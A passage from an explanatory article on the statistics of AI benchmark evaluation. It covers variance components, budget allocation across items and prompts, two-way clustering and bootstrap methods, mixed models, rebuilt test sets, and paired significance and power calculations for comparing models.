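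In this theory, a pilot called a G-study estimates the variance components from a small crossed design. A calculation called a D-study then divides each component by the number of items, prompts, judges or runs that a planned evaluation would average over. This lets the evaluator compare designs before running any of them.

Studies often report a reliability instead of a standard error. Reliability is signal/(signal + error), where the signal is the variance between the things being measured. The signal therefore depends on the study. Kishore wants to distinguish between learners' written requests, so differences between requests are signal. For a benchmark score, differences between items are a source of error.

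Ratings can therefore be highly reliable even when their average is very uncertain. In Kishore's simulated data, ratings averaged over four wordings and three judges had a reliability of .93. His variance components imply that the mean rating of all 120 requests has a standard error of 0.22 on the scale of 0 to 5. Some wordings and judges are stricter than others, which accounts for 80% of the variance of that mean. The item-level standard error alone would be 0.10.

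Kishore's design calculation shows what extra calls would buy for each request:

| Wordings | Judges | Runs | Calls per request | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | .74 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | .78 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | .84 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | .88 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | .93 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 60 | .94 |

Four calls spread over two wordings and two judges do better than five reruns of one combination. Going from 12 calls to 60 by adding reruns gains almost nothing.

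The rise from .93 to .98 when the judges are fixed, mentioned in the first section, comes entirely from the judges' disagreements about particular requests. These have a variance of 0.154, or 0.051 after averaging over three judges, and fixing the judges moves that 0.051 from the error to the signal. Kishore also gives dependability, a stricter measure that counts differences in overall strictness as error and suits pass marks and other absolute levels. It rises from .90 to .96.

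### Dividing a budget between items and prompts

If every call costs the same and new items are free, the best division has a simple formula. Let T be the total number of calls, so that N = T/C with one run per cell. The full variance becomes AC/T + B/C + E/T, which is smallest when:

- C = √(BT/A)

In the worked example, 500 calls give C = 1.7. Two configurations with 250 items each would have a combined standard error of 3.45 points, compared with 4.27 for five configurations with 100 items. With 50,000 calls, the best number is 17 configurations with about 2,900 items, and the standard error falls from 1.40 to 1.03. Large budgets should therefore buy more of both. (An evaluator with two configurations can hardly estimate B from the results, so B has to come from a pilot.)

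Messing's model has more terms but works in the same way. For one model at a fixed temperature, and leaving out small terms for temperature, the variance of a score is:

- A/N + B/C + I/(NC) + W/(NCK)

Here C is the number of prompts. The April 2026 version of his paper applied this to 200 MMLU questions. Three models answered each question eight times with every combination of five prompts and three temperatures, for a total of 72,000 calls. For a single model, his published components are about A = 0.101, B = 0.003, I = 0.011 and W = 0.028. The standard errors in the last column follow from those values.

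| Items | Prompts | Runs | Calls | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 200 | 6.1 |
| 200 | 1 | 3 | 600 | 6.0 |
| 200 | 3 | 1 | 600 | 4.0 |
| 200 | 5 | 1 | 1,000 | 3.4 |

Tripling the number of prompts cuts the standard error by a third, but tripling the number of runs doesn't reduce it. B is about 2% of the variance in individual answers, but it makes up about 80% of the variance of a 200-question score from one prompt.

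Messing then compared three ways of using the same number of calls, over 1,000 simulated repetitions. Two used a single prompt, one with three runs per question and the other with one. The third followed the design calculation, adding questions until all 200 were in use and then adding prompts. Both single-prompt strategies stopped improving once the questions ran out, while the third kept improving and ended with about half the error.

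Its 95% intervals had at least 98% coverage, compared with 91% to 93% for the single-prompt intervals. Its intervals were wider than necessary, probably because they allowed for new questions, while the true value was an average over the same 200.

Using all 200 questions before adding a second prompt is sensible if those questions are the target. If the target is MMLU-style questions in general, the same variance components imply that it is better to add a second prompt much earlier. With 200 calls, two prompts on 100 questions would have a standard error of 5.2 points, compared with 6.1 for one prompt on all 200.

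A bigger problem with this example is that one of its five prompts was probably faulty. In the later version of the paper, described in the previous section, Messing excluded one of five MMLU prompts because it changed the answer format. That prompt was probably among the five here and may account for most of B. The other four prompts' scores were within 1.4 points of each other, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. With that value, using three prompts would reduce the standard error only from about 2.7 points to 2.4. The arithmetic of the design calculation is sound, but one faulty prompt in a pilot can lead to a misallocated budget.

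### How far to trust a pilot

Messing suggests a pilot of at least 30 items, two prompts and three runs, which takes 180 calls and costs less than a dollar. This is enough to find the largest variance component but not to measure it well. He tested a larger pilot on ratings of political ideology by taking 30 items and three prompts from a full study of 150 items and five prompts. When judges compared two responses, the pilot's forecast of the full study's variance was within 5.8%. When they rated single responses from 1 to 5, the forecast was 25.5% too low. Both pilots ranked the main components correctly. Because the pilot data were part of the full data, a new pilot would probably do somewhat worse.

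Components from one model can be badly wrong for another. In Messing's simulations, forecasts for a noisy model were off by 55% to 59% when they used components from a steady model, and forecasts for a steady model were off by 127% to 154% when they used components from a noisy one. The recommendation about what to add first was still correct about nine times in ten.

Some goals are out of reach however many items the budget allows. Anand had nine judge models rate 42 AI systems (14 models with three prompts each) on questions from several benchmarks. Here the signal is the variance between systems, and the error that matters most is the judge's particular taste for some systems over others. More questions don't average out that taste, so with one judge the reliability can never exceed:

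- variance between systems / (variance between systems + variance of judges' tastes)

On MT-Bench this ceiling was 0.60, well below the conventional target of 0.80. On AlpacaEval 2, one judge needed 153 questions to match two judges with 30.

The ceilings depend heavily on which judges are included. Anand's nine judges included an outdated model and a deliberately weak one. With only the six current models, the ceilings for three of the four question sets exceeded 0.80, and the ceiling for MT-Bench rose to 0.798. Even then, MT-Bench needed five judges to reach 0.80 with a realistic number of questions.

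### Two-way clustering

The formulas above assume a complete table, but many real tables have gaps because responses fail or some judges marked only some answers. Mixed models, which NIST also uses, can still estimate the components. When Kishore deleted 3% of the ratings at random, no component changed by more than .001.

Two-way clustering avoids estimating the components at all. It extends the clustered standard error to answers that belong to two groups at once: all the answers to the same item, and all the answers under the same configuration. The calculation has three steps:

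1. Compute the variance of the score with items as the clusters.
2. Compute it again with configurations as the clusters, and add the two.
3. Subtract the variance obtained by treating all NC answers as independent.

The last step removes the overlap, as subtracting E/(NC) does, but it removes slightly too much. Treating all the answers as independent gives a variance of about (A + B + E)/(NC), which is larger than E/(NC) because it includes A and B. The excess is negligible with many items and many configurations. With few configurations, the combined standard error is too small, as the one-way clustered standard error is with few clusters.

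### Resampling items and configurations together

The bootstrap has a two-way version too. The evaluator draws N items with replacement, separately draws C configurations with replacement, and keeps the drawn configurations' answers to the drawn items. If an item is drawn twice and a configuration three times, that configuration's answer to that item counts six times. The rest works as in the ordinary bootstrap. Owen calls this the pigeonhole bootstrap, after a sampling model from the 1950s.

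Drawing rows and columns separately keeps related answers together. In Owen's example of about 100 million Netflix film ratings, resampling individual ratings instead would understate the variance due to films by a factor of about 56,000, because ratings of the same film are far from independent.

Owen and Eckles (2012), in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order*, cite a proof from 2000 that no resampling method from a very broad class gives an unbiased variance for crossed data, even for a plain average over a complete table. The two-way bootstrap counts the remainder about three times. With a third factor, such as judges in addition to items and prompts, the highest-order remainder is counted about seven times. Owen and Eckles consider this acceptable because the other terms usually dominate, and an interval a little too wide is better than one far too narrow. Owen mentions a correction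 that subtracts twice the ordinary bootstrap's variance from the two-way estimate, but the result can be negative.

The table applies each method to the worked example with five configurations. Each figure is a standard error in points, calculated as the square root of the method's average variance over many repetitions.

| Method | 100 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 4.27 | 1.40 |
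| Adding the two squares without subtracting | 4.43 | 1.41 |
| Two-way clustering | 3.90 | 1.39 |
| Bootstrap over items and configurations | 4.46 | 1.28 |
| Bootstrap over individual answers | 2.09 | 0.21 |

The two-way bootstrap is slightly too wide with 100 items, where the remainder still matters. With 10,000 items it is too narrow, because resampling from only five configurations understates B by a fifth. For a plain average over a complete table, the direct formula is more accurate than either alternative and easier to compute. As with items alone, the bootstrap is worth using mainly for scores such as F1. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that it works for a wide range of statistics in large samples, meaning many configurations as well as many items.

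### Too few configurations

A bootstrap from a handful of configurations can also go wrong in individual draws. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) puts the chance that a particular answer appears in a two-way resample at about 40%. With five configurations, about one resample in ten contains only one or two of them. *A New Bayesian Bootstrap for Quantitative Trade and Spatial Models* (2025) reports this problem in an economic data set with six industries, where about 2% of the resamples contained only two industries, which made part of the calculation fail. The results included extreme outliers, and about 0.5% of the draws produced a negative variance.

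The direct formula has a version of this problem, because its estimate of B is very imprecise. In Kishore's study, the estimated variance in strictness between the three judges was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. The standard deviation between judges could therefore be anywhere from 0.14 to 2.0 points on a 5-point scale. He recommends using six to ten wordings, which are easy to write. Suitable judges are harder to find, so he suggests treating them as fixed if necessary and narrowing the claim accordingly.

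The multiplier for the interval should reflect this imprecision. A common approximation, named after the statistician Franklin Satterthwaite, gives the combined standard error its own degrees of freedom for Student's t distribution:

- degrees of freedom = V² / [u²/(N − 1) + w²/(C − 1)]

V is the combined variance, u is the squared item-level standard error and w is the squared configuration-level standard error. With 100 items in the worked example, this gives about 63 degrees of freedom and a multiplier of 2.0. With 10,000 items, it gives 4.7 degrees of freedom and a multiplier of about 2.6, because nearly all the combined variance is now estimated from only five configurations. The 95% margin is then 3.7 points instead of 2.7. Messing finds that intervals using the ordinary multiplier of 1.96 cover the true value only 80% to 90% of the time when there are about three prompts. He recommends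 simulating new data sets from the fitted model and computing the interval from them.

### Settings that were not crossed

The rule for combining the two standard errors applies only when every configuration uses the same items. If each prompt instead gets its own fresh set of n items, one prompt may draw an easier set than another, so item difficulty no longer cancels when configuration scores are compared. The variance of the scores becomes B + (A + E)/n, and dividing it by C gives the full variance of the average. The configuration-level standard error then already includes the variation from the choice of items, so adding an item-level term would count it twice.

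Other designs change two settings at once, for example by pairing each prompt with a different judge. If the pairs are independent draws, the spread of their scores still gives a valid configuration-level standard error. But this design can't separate the prompts' contribution to the spread from the judges', so it doesn't show whether to add more prompts or more judges.

The opposite arrangement, in which every judge scores every prompt wording, is good for estimating components but easy to misread. Four wordings and three judges make 12 combinations, but these aren't 12 independent draws, because there are only three judges and a strict one lowers four of the 12 scores together. Using s/√C with C = 12 ignores this dependence. The configuration term should be the wording variance divided by 4, plus the judge variance divided by 3, plus their interaction divided by 12. With Kishore's components,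 that gives a configuration-level standard error of 0.20 points on the rating scale, while s/√12 gives about half as much.

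## Which claims each standard error supports

The right error bar depends on whether a claim is about benchmark accuracy (accuracy on the benchmark's exact questions) or generalized accuracy (accuracy on all similar questions). *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) compares several ways of calculating error bars for each.

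### Two kinds of accuracy

Keller and colleagues used results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (academic questions in several languages). For GPQA-Diamond, NIST compares the 95% intervals from three methods:

| Method | Interval for benchmark accuracy | Interval for generalized accuracy |
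|---|---|---|
| Simple average, with standard error s/√N | Much too wide | Valid, but the widest of the three |
| Average over several answers per question, with a formula for each target | Valid | Valid and narrower |
| Mixed model | Not compared | Narrowest, if its assumptions hold |

All three methods give similar scores, so the choice of method mainly affects the error bar. An evaluator who used the simple average's item-level standard error for benchmark accuracy could miss a real difference between two models.

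Some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Wang gives an example with 100 true-or-false questions. Model A gets 50 right, model B gets 52, and neither ever changes its answers. B is certainly better on these questions, since a rerun would give the same two scores. But on a different 100 questions, either model's total could easily move by five, so a lead of two is almost no evidence that B would score higher again.

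### The mixed model

The third method in the table is a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM). It works with the log-odds of a right answer, log(p/(1 − p)), because log-odds can take any value while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. In its simplest form:

- log-odds of a right answer = ability of the AI model − difficulty of the question

The method is "mixed" because it treats AI models as fixed factors and questions as random ones. It estimates a separate ability for each model, and it treats the questions' difficulties as draws from a bell curve whose width it also estimates. Generalized accuracy is a model's average chance of success over the whole curve, including difficulties that no question in the benchmark has.

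Suppose a model has an ability of 1, and question difficulties have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The model has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty, but its generalized accuracy is only about 65%. Its chance falls to 5% on a question two standard deviations harder than average, but rises only to 99% on a question two standard deviations easier.

The simple average needs the questions to be a random sample, and so does the GLMM. The simplest GLMM also assumes that:

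- a hard question lowers every model's log-odds by the same amount
- difficulties follow a bell curve
- repeated answers to a question are independent, given the model's ability and the question's difficulty

These assumptions let the evaluator use the results of all 22 models to estimate how hard each question is. NIST found that the GLMM gave scores similar to those from the simpler methods, but with narrower intervals, provided the assumptions suited the data. If they don't, the narrower interval may be wrong. For example, a benchmark might have many easy questions and a separate group of nearly impossible ones, which a single bell curve would describe badly. The fitted model offers some ways to check for this.

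GLMMs can also be hard to fit. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, fitted one to each of 20 AI models' results on maths problems, and some of the fits did not converge. The usual significance test sometimes gave a different result from a bootstrap, even when the software gave no warning. They switched to the bootstrap, resampling whole groups of related questions 2,000 times for each AI model and prompt format.

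Besides producing intervals, a GLMM can split the variance into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question (B and W in the section on repeated runs). NIST's example uses two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. "Penguins in a Table" consists of word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies" asks whether arguments are valid. The models were more consistent on each "Penguins" question than on each "Formal Fallacies" question, but their results varied more from one "Penguins" question to another.

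With one answer per question, the total variance is roughly 0.83 × 0.17 = 0.14 for both tasks, so benchmarks of equal size would have about the same item-level standard error. The run-level standard error would be smaller for the table questions. Extra runs would reduce the item-level standard error more for the fallacy questions, because more of their variance comes from random differences between runs.

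### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists argued about whether test materials are a sample long before anyone tested language models. Herbert Clark made the best-known case that they are in 1973, using a thought experiment that Edmund Coleman had proposed in 1964. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) applies it to AI.

Suppose people are equally good at spelling nouns and verbs. A psychologist who believes that nouns are easier picks some of each at random and happens to get easy nouns. Every participant gets the same words, so recruiting more participants only makes the false result look more certain. A second psychologist picks different words and finds, just as convincingly, that verbs are easier. Each result is true only of the words tested, not of nouns and verbs in general. Clark called this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy.

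Runs are like the participants in this story: adding more of them reveals nothing about whether the items were unusually easy.

Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1976). In extreme cases, the mistake made false positives at least ten times as common as intended, so a test at the 5% level produced them at least half the time.

Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, simulated brain-scanning experiments in which people look at faces or words. They compared the usual analysis, which treats these materials as fixed, with one that treats them as random. With moderate variation between materials, treating them as random reduced the strength of the evidence by an average of 17% for 16 people and 64 materials, and by 67% for 64 people and 16 materials. When the materials didn't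 differ in their effects, the two analyses agreed closely unless there were very few materials. So treating items as fixed overstates the evidence most when there are many repetitions of a few varied items, as in an agent benchmark with 30 tasks and dozens of runs.

The main argument for treating items as random is that readers seldom care about the items themselves. Westfall and colleagues imagine two titles for the same brain-scanning paper. One reports a stronger response to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak", and the other reports a stronger response to nouns than to verbs. Nearly every researcher would choose the second title, but the statistical analysis has to support it. Miller uses the same argument to justify imagining a population of benchmark questions.

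Yarkoni, in *The generalizability crisis*, extends the complaint to other things that psychologists want to generalize over, such as tasks and research sites. For AI evaluations, these would include prompts, judges and human raters. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) gives an example from a multilingual benchmark of emotional expression, in which three annotators rated the output of eight systems. A test across items, using the average of the three ratings, found significant differences in 19 of the 28 pairs of systems, or 13 after correcting for the number of tests. A test that treated the annotators as a sample found no significant differences.

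Three annotators are too few to prove that the systems are equally good. But all three agreed on which system was better in only 5 of the 28 pairs, fewer than the 7 expected if each had chosen at random.

### Objections to the item population

The obvious objection is that nobody draws benchmark items at random. People write or collect them, discard those with disputed answers, and often keep those that current models get wrong. GPQA-Diamond, for example, keeps only questions that expert reviewers answered correctly and most skilled non-experts did not. The "population of similar questions" is then the questions the same people would have produced by the same process, which is hard to define. The mix of subjects also matters. NIST found that chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models, so an edition of GPQA-Diamond with more chemistry would probably produce lower scores.

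Psychologists face the same problem. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?*, a tutorial, describes experimental stimuli as a random sample of those the researchers could have presented, although researchers usually pick them by hand. The best defence of treating items as a random sample is that treating them as fixed is worse when the claim is about a skill, because it assumes that the choice of items adds no uncertainty. The item-level standard error is at least based on the differences between the items in the benchmark.

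It is usually safest to read that error bar as a minimum. Ball and colleagues make this point about the formula √(p(1 − p)/N), which gives only a lower bound if anything besides the sampled items varies. (A fixed mix of subjects and difficulty is an exception, as Qiu's tests on MATH-500 showed.)

Their own experiment literally meets the sampling assumption. They asked GPT-4, now an old model, to count how often one word appeared in a list made up of two repeated words. There are 2²⁰ (about a million) possible 20-word lists, and a computer drew 500 lists at random for each condition. The table gives the percentage of correct counts.

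| Condition | 10 words | 20 words | 40 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mango" and "peach", equally likely | 89.0 | 48.2 | 12.6 |
| "Airedale" and "aspidistra" instead | 91.2 | 29.6 | 7.6 |
| "Mango" 70% of the time | 70.2 | 30.8 | 17.6 |
| Original words, question after the list | 96.6 | 76.2 | 21.0 |
| 95% margin for the first row | ±2.7 | ±4.4 | ±2.9 |

For lists of 20 words, moving the question from before the list to after it raised the score by 28 points, more than six times the margin. Because the objects and the wording were fixed, the margin is valid only for random lists of mangoes and peaches with that wording, not for counting in general. True random sampling is possible here only because the population is so narrow, and few people would care about a claim limited to it. To make a broader claim, an evaluator has to vary the objects and the wording too, and no set of either will be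 complete.

A second objection is that sometimes the only items of interest are those on the test, as with the driving theory test in the first section or a company's list of 40 questions that its customer-service model must answer correctly. Westfall and colleagues allow for this too. They reviewed 100 brain-scanning experiments and counted those that should have treated their materials as random, leaving out any whose materials made up the whole population of interest. Even with doubtful cases excluded, they counted 63.

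This exception is reasonable, but only if the claim is limited to the questions on the list. If the company advertises that its model "understands customers' questions", its claim also covers other questions.

Clark's example also differs from most model comparisons because its nouns and verbs are different words, so an easy set of nouns helps only one side. Two AI models normally answer the same questions, so an easy set helps both. Raaijmakers et al. (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, say Clark profoundly affected how language experiments are analyzed, but also discuss common misconceptions about the problem. If experimenters match the words in two conditions, for instance by length and frequency, an unlucky choice of words can distort the comparison less. Using the same items for both models is the closest possible match, but a set of items can still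 suit one model's strengths.

### Tests rebuilt with new items

The direct way to check a claim about new items is to write some. If the old and new sets were random draws from the same population, a model's two scores should differ only by chance, with a standard error of:

- √(SE² for the old items + SE² for the new items)

In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Image classifiers scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new photographs, but their ranking hardly changed. With 10,000 new photographs and 50,000 old ones, the standard error of the difference is about half a point, so the drop was more than 20 standard errors.

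Logan Engstrom and colleagues later traced most of the drop to how Recht's team had chosen the photographs. That team had tried to match the old and new images on how often annotators agreed with the label, but its estimates of that rate were noisy, which made the new set harder than intended. Correcting for this left less than 4 points of the drop unexplained. So even researchers who tried to copy a benchmark faithfully sampled from a somewhat different population.

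Results on grade-school maths showed a different pattern. GSM1k, released in 2024, has about 1,200 new problems in the style of the benchmark GSM8K. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, over four times the standard error of the difference, while the leading models of the time lost little. If the new problems were simply harder, all the models should have scored lower. A drop in only some of them suggests that those models had seen the old problems, or close copies, during training.

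*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) likewise concludes that benchmark scores reflect both memorization and generalization. Memorization can make the item-level standard error smaller and more misleading, down to zero for a model that has memorized every answer. Keeping the items secret helps against memorization but not against a shift in difficulty from one edition to the next. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, a NIST program announced in July 2026 tests models on data that developers cannot access.

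Results from a rebuilt test are also easy to overinterpret. GSM-Symbolic, the set of templated problems that Qiu used, has 50 variants of each of 100 GSM8K problems, with different names and numbers. The GSM-Symbolic paper reported that 25 models consistently did worse on the variants, and presented this as a sign of limits in logical reasoning. Długosz and colleagues re-tested 20 of the models with a GLMM that accounted for the difficulty of each template. Only eight of the changes were statistically significant, even before any correction for testing 20 models.

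They also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what GSM-Symbolic had reported. When they accounted for the size of the numbers, half of the remaining cases were no longer significant. For five of the eight models, the effect was also no longer significant under any of the four alternative prompt formats they tried, two of which asked for Python code instead of a written solution.

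The other 12 models may also have been affected, since with only 100 original problems, a real drop of a few points can easily fail to reach significance. But the consistency across models is weaker evidence than it looks, because every model answered the same 100 original problems and faced the same shift toward larger numbers.

An edition of a benchmark therefore behaves much like a configuration, and an evaluator with only one edition can't estimate how much scores tend to shift between editions. The item-level standard error covers the variation from sampling items made in one way, but a rebuilt test also changes how the items are made.

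### Matching the claim to the standard error

Checking whether a second measurement agrees with the first requires a wider margin than the ordinary confidence interval, because the second score has its own random error. The variance of the difference is the sum of the two scores' variances, so if both measurements have the same design, the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of either score. A 95% confidence interval around the first score will contain the second only about 83% of the time.

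For GPT-4.1's score of 59.6% on the LeetCode problems, the 95% margin was 2.05 points for the same 99 problems and 9.1 points for new ones. A second set of five runs should score within about 2.9 points of the first on the same problems, or within about 12.9 points on 99 new ones.

The distinction matters even more for prompts. The 12 judge prompts that Zhang tried on DeepSeek V3's responses gave a mean harmful rate of 26.2%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. The configuration-level standard error of 2.5 points applies to the average over all such prompts. For one more prompt, the right figure is:

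- s × √(1 + 1/C) = 8.8 × √(13/12) = 9.2 points

Applying the multiplier for 12 prompts gives a range of about 6% to 46%, even if the prompts count as independent draws. The average is known fairly well, but the result another team would get from a single prompt is uncertain.

No standard error supports the claim that a model will do well in use. Real users' requests are not sampled from the benchmark's population, and a mistake may do far more harm in some jobs than in others. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* lists two related errors: inferring broad occupational competence from narrow benchmarks, and treating average accuracy as proof of fitness for high-stakes work. A trial on a sample of real requests would support such a claim much better, and its results would also need an error bar.

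Kishore asks researchers to state whether they treat their judges as fixed or random, and doing the same for items and prompts would help. The table is for evaluators who have already decided which claim to make.

| Claim | Standard error that supports it | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| A rerun on the same items would agree | Run-level | Nothing but the model's random choices changes between runs |
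| New items of the same kind would agree | Item-level, clustered if items are related | The new items come from the same process, and the model has not memorized the old ones |
| Another reasonable prompt would agree | Configuration-level for the average over prompts; s√(1 + 1/C) for one more prompt | The tested prompts fairly represent the reasonable ones |
| New items and another prompt would both agree | Combined, with extra width if the new score uses only one prompt | The conditions for new items and for new prompts both hold |
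| The model will do well in use | None | Needs separate evidence from real use |

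## Comparing two models

Most claims about benchmark scores are that one model beats another or beats its own previous version. Miller uses two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought, to show how to test such claims. They score 65.5% and 63.0% on the 5,000 MATH problems, each with a standard error of about 0.7 points. Their 95% intervals, 64.2% to 66.8% and 61.7% to 64.3%, overlap slightly, so many readers would conclude that the models might be equally good.

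Chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. If the models were equally good, a gap this large would appear in about one in 100 comparisons where each model was tested on a separate set of problems. It would appear in about one in several thousand where both were tested on the same problems, with a typical overlap in the ones they got wrong.

### Overlapping error bars

If two scores are independent and each has a standard error of s, their difference has a standard error of √2 × s, or about 1.41s. The difference is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 × √2 × s, or about 2.77s. But the two 95% intervals overlap until the scores are 2 × 1.96s = 3.92s apart, so a difference between 2.77s and 3.92s is significant even though the intervals overlap.

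*Inference by eye* (Cumming, 2008) gives a rule for reading such charts. If two independent 95% intervals just touch, the p-value (the chance of a gap at least this large between equally good models) is about 0.01. If they overlap by about half the length of one arm, the p-value is about 0.05. *Contrasting Diversity Values* found in simulations that 84% intervals are about the right length for judging significance by overlap.

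These rules assume independent scores, but two models tested on the same items don't have them, because a hard set of items lowers both scores. Each model's error bar includes this shared variation, which largely cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The difference may therefore be clear even when the error bars overlap a lot.

### Differences item by item

The paired method subtracts first and averages afterwards. If Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the two models' results on item i, the difference on that item is Dᵢ = Aᵢ − Bᵢ. The mean of the N differences equals the difference between the two scores, so the ordinary item-level formula applies to it:

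- paired standard error = s_D/√N

Here s_D is the standard deviation of the differences. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, which gives an equivalent formula:

- paired standard error = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

SE_A and SE_B are the models' item-level standard errors, and r is the correlation between their results across items. If both standard errors equal SE, the formula simplifies to SE × √(2(1 − r)).

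| Correlation between models | Paired standard error, relative to one model's | Items needed, relative to an unpaired test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 1.22 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 0.71 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 10% |

The correlation comes entirely from the same items being easy or hard for both models. Random variation between runs adds nothing to it, because the two models' answers are sampled independently. Averaging several runs reduces this variation and so raises the correlation.

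Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured correlations from 0.45 to 0.99 between neighboring models among the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A correlation of 0.99 probably means that one model is a light modification of the other.

Pairing requires both models' results on every item. If developers publish only total scores, an outsider has to use the unpaired formula, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does. For clustered items, Miller applies the clustered formula to the differences instead of the scores.

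### Counting the items only one model solves

For right-or-wrong items, the paired test needs only two counts. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives a made-up 20-item example that compares a repair method called DRAGO with plain prompting.

| | DRAGO right | DRAGO wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain prompting right** | 7 | 1 |
| **Plain prompting wrong** | 8 | 4 |

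DRAGO scores 15 out of 20 and plain prompting 8 out of 20, a difference of 35 points. Let f be the 8 items that only DRAGO solves and b the one item that only plain prompting solves. Each of these nine items has a difference of +1 or −1, and the other 11 have a difference of 0, so:

- difference = (f − b)/N = 7/20 = 0.35
- paired standard error ≈ √(f + b − (f − b)²/N)/N = √(9 − 2.45)/20 = 0.128

The unpaired formula would give 0.146. The gain is small because the correlation is only 0.24.

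Nine disagreements are too few for a normal approximation, but McNemar's exact test doesn't need one. If the two methods were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one. The chance that at least eight of the nine would favor a particular method is (9 + 1)/512, or about 2%, and counting equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles it to 3.9%. Dividing 0.35 by 0.128 and using the normal distribution would give a p-value of 0.6%, which greatly overstates the evidence.

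The 11 items on which the methods agree don't affect the p-value, but they do affect the size of the difference. If the methods agreed on 191 items instead of 11 and disagreed on the same nine, the p-value would still be 3.9%, but the difference would be only 3.5 points.

Items with partial credit need a different test. One option in *evalci* randomly flips the sign of each item's score difference, repeats this many times, and counts how often the mean difference is at least as large as the observed one. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals for the difference when the benchmark is small.

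*DRBENCHER* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, compared models on 268 questions using McNemar's paired test. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20.1%, significantly better than GPT-5.2's 10.6%. Opus's lead over Gemini Flash, which scored 18.4%, had a p-value of 0.24. An unpaired test would give about 0.6, so pairing lowered the p-value, but the difference still wasn't significant. That doesn't show that the two models are equally good, since the test could easily have missed a real difference of two or three points.

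### How many items a comparison needs

The power of a test is the chance that it detects a real difference of a given size. If the true difference is 1.96 standard errors, the measured difference will fall below that threshold about half the time, and the test will miss a real improvement. For 80% power, the true difference has to be 2.80 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84).

Miller turns this into a formula for the number of items:

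- N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + (W_A + W_B)/K)/δ²

δ is the smallest true difference worth detecting. ω² is the variance across items of the difference between the two models' chances of success. W_A and W_B are their within-item variances, and each model answers every item K times. More runs shrink the second part of the bracket but leave ω² alone.

In Miller's first case, there is no run noise and ω² is 1/9. Detecting a difference of 3 points then takes about 969 items, and he concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. His second case has 198 items, with W equal to 1/6 for both models. The detectable difference is 13.2 points with one answer per item and 7.5 with ten, and it would still be about 6.6 with unlimited answers.

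There is a slip in these examples. Miller bases the 1/9 on a correlation of 0.5 between the models' chances of success, but his assumptions then give 1/12, while 1/9 fits a correlation of 1/3. The conclusions barely change:

| | ω² = 1/9 (Miller's figures) | ω² = 1/12 (correlation of 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Items needed to detect 3 points | 969 | 727 |
| Detectable difference, 198 items, one answer each | 13.2 points | 12.9 points |
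| Detectable difference, 198 items, ten answers each | 7.5 points | 6.8 points |

Kotawala used a calculation of this kind to check public leaderboards. He calls a gap resolved if the benchmark has enough items to detect a true gap of that size with 80% power, meaning the observed gap is at least 2.8 paired standard errors. Of 40 comparisons between five small open models on four benchmarks, 11 were unresolved. No gap of 2 points or less was resolved, and every gap above 5 points was. On MMLU-Pro, four of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten were unresolved, even with 12,032 questions.

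This standard is stricter than significance. For example, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B were 0.46 points apart on the 10,042 items of HellaSwag. The p-value was 0.049 with the usual approximation and 0.054 with the exact test, and HellaSwag had only about half the items needed to meet the stricter standard.

Pairing reduced the number of items needed by a median factor of 2.15 in the 40 comparisons. (Kotawala attributes his unpaired baseline formula to Miller, but the sample-size formula in Miller's paper is the paired one above.) Kotawala also warns against starting from a sample-size formula that includes the variance of only one of the two scores, because multiplying its result by 1 − r gives about half the number of items needed. For scores of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, this shortcut gives 515 items instead of the correct 1,028.

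Clusters can affect the number of questions needed more than any of this. The fourth and fifth models on MMLU-Pro were 6.6 points apart, which should take only 432 independent questions to detect. But much of the gap came from particular subjects. Treating the 14 subjects as a sample of possible subjects raised the requirement to 13,621 questions, more than the benchmark has. An evaluator who only wants to compare the models on those 14 subjects can ignore the clustering by subject.

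### Wang's all-pairs measurements

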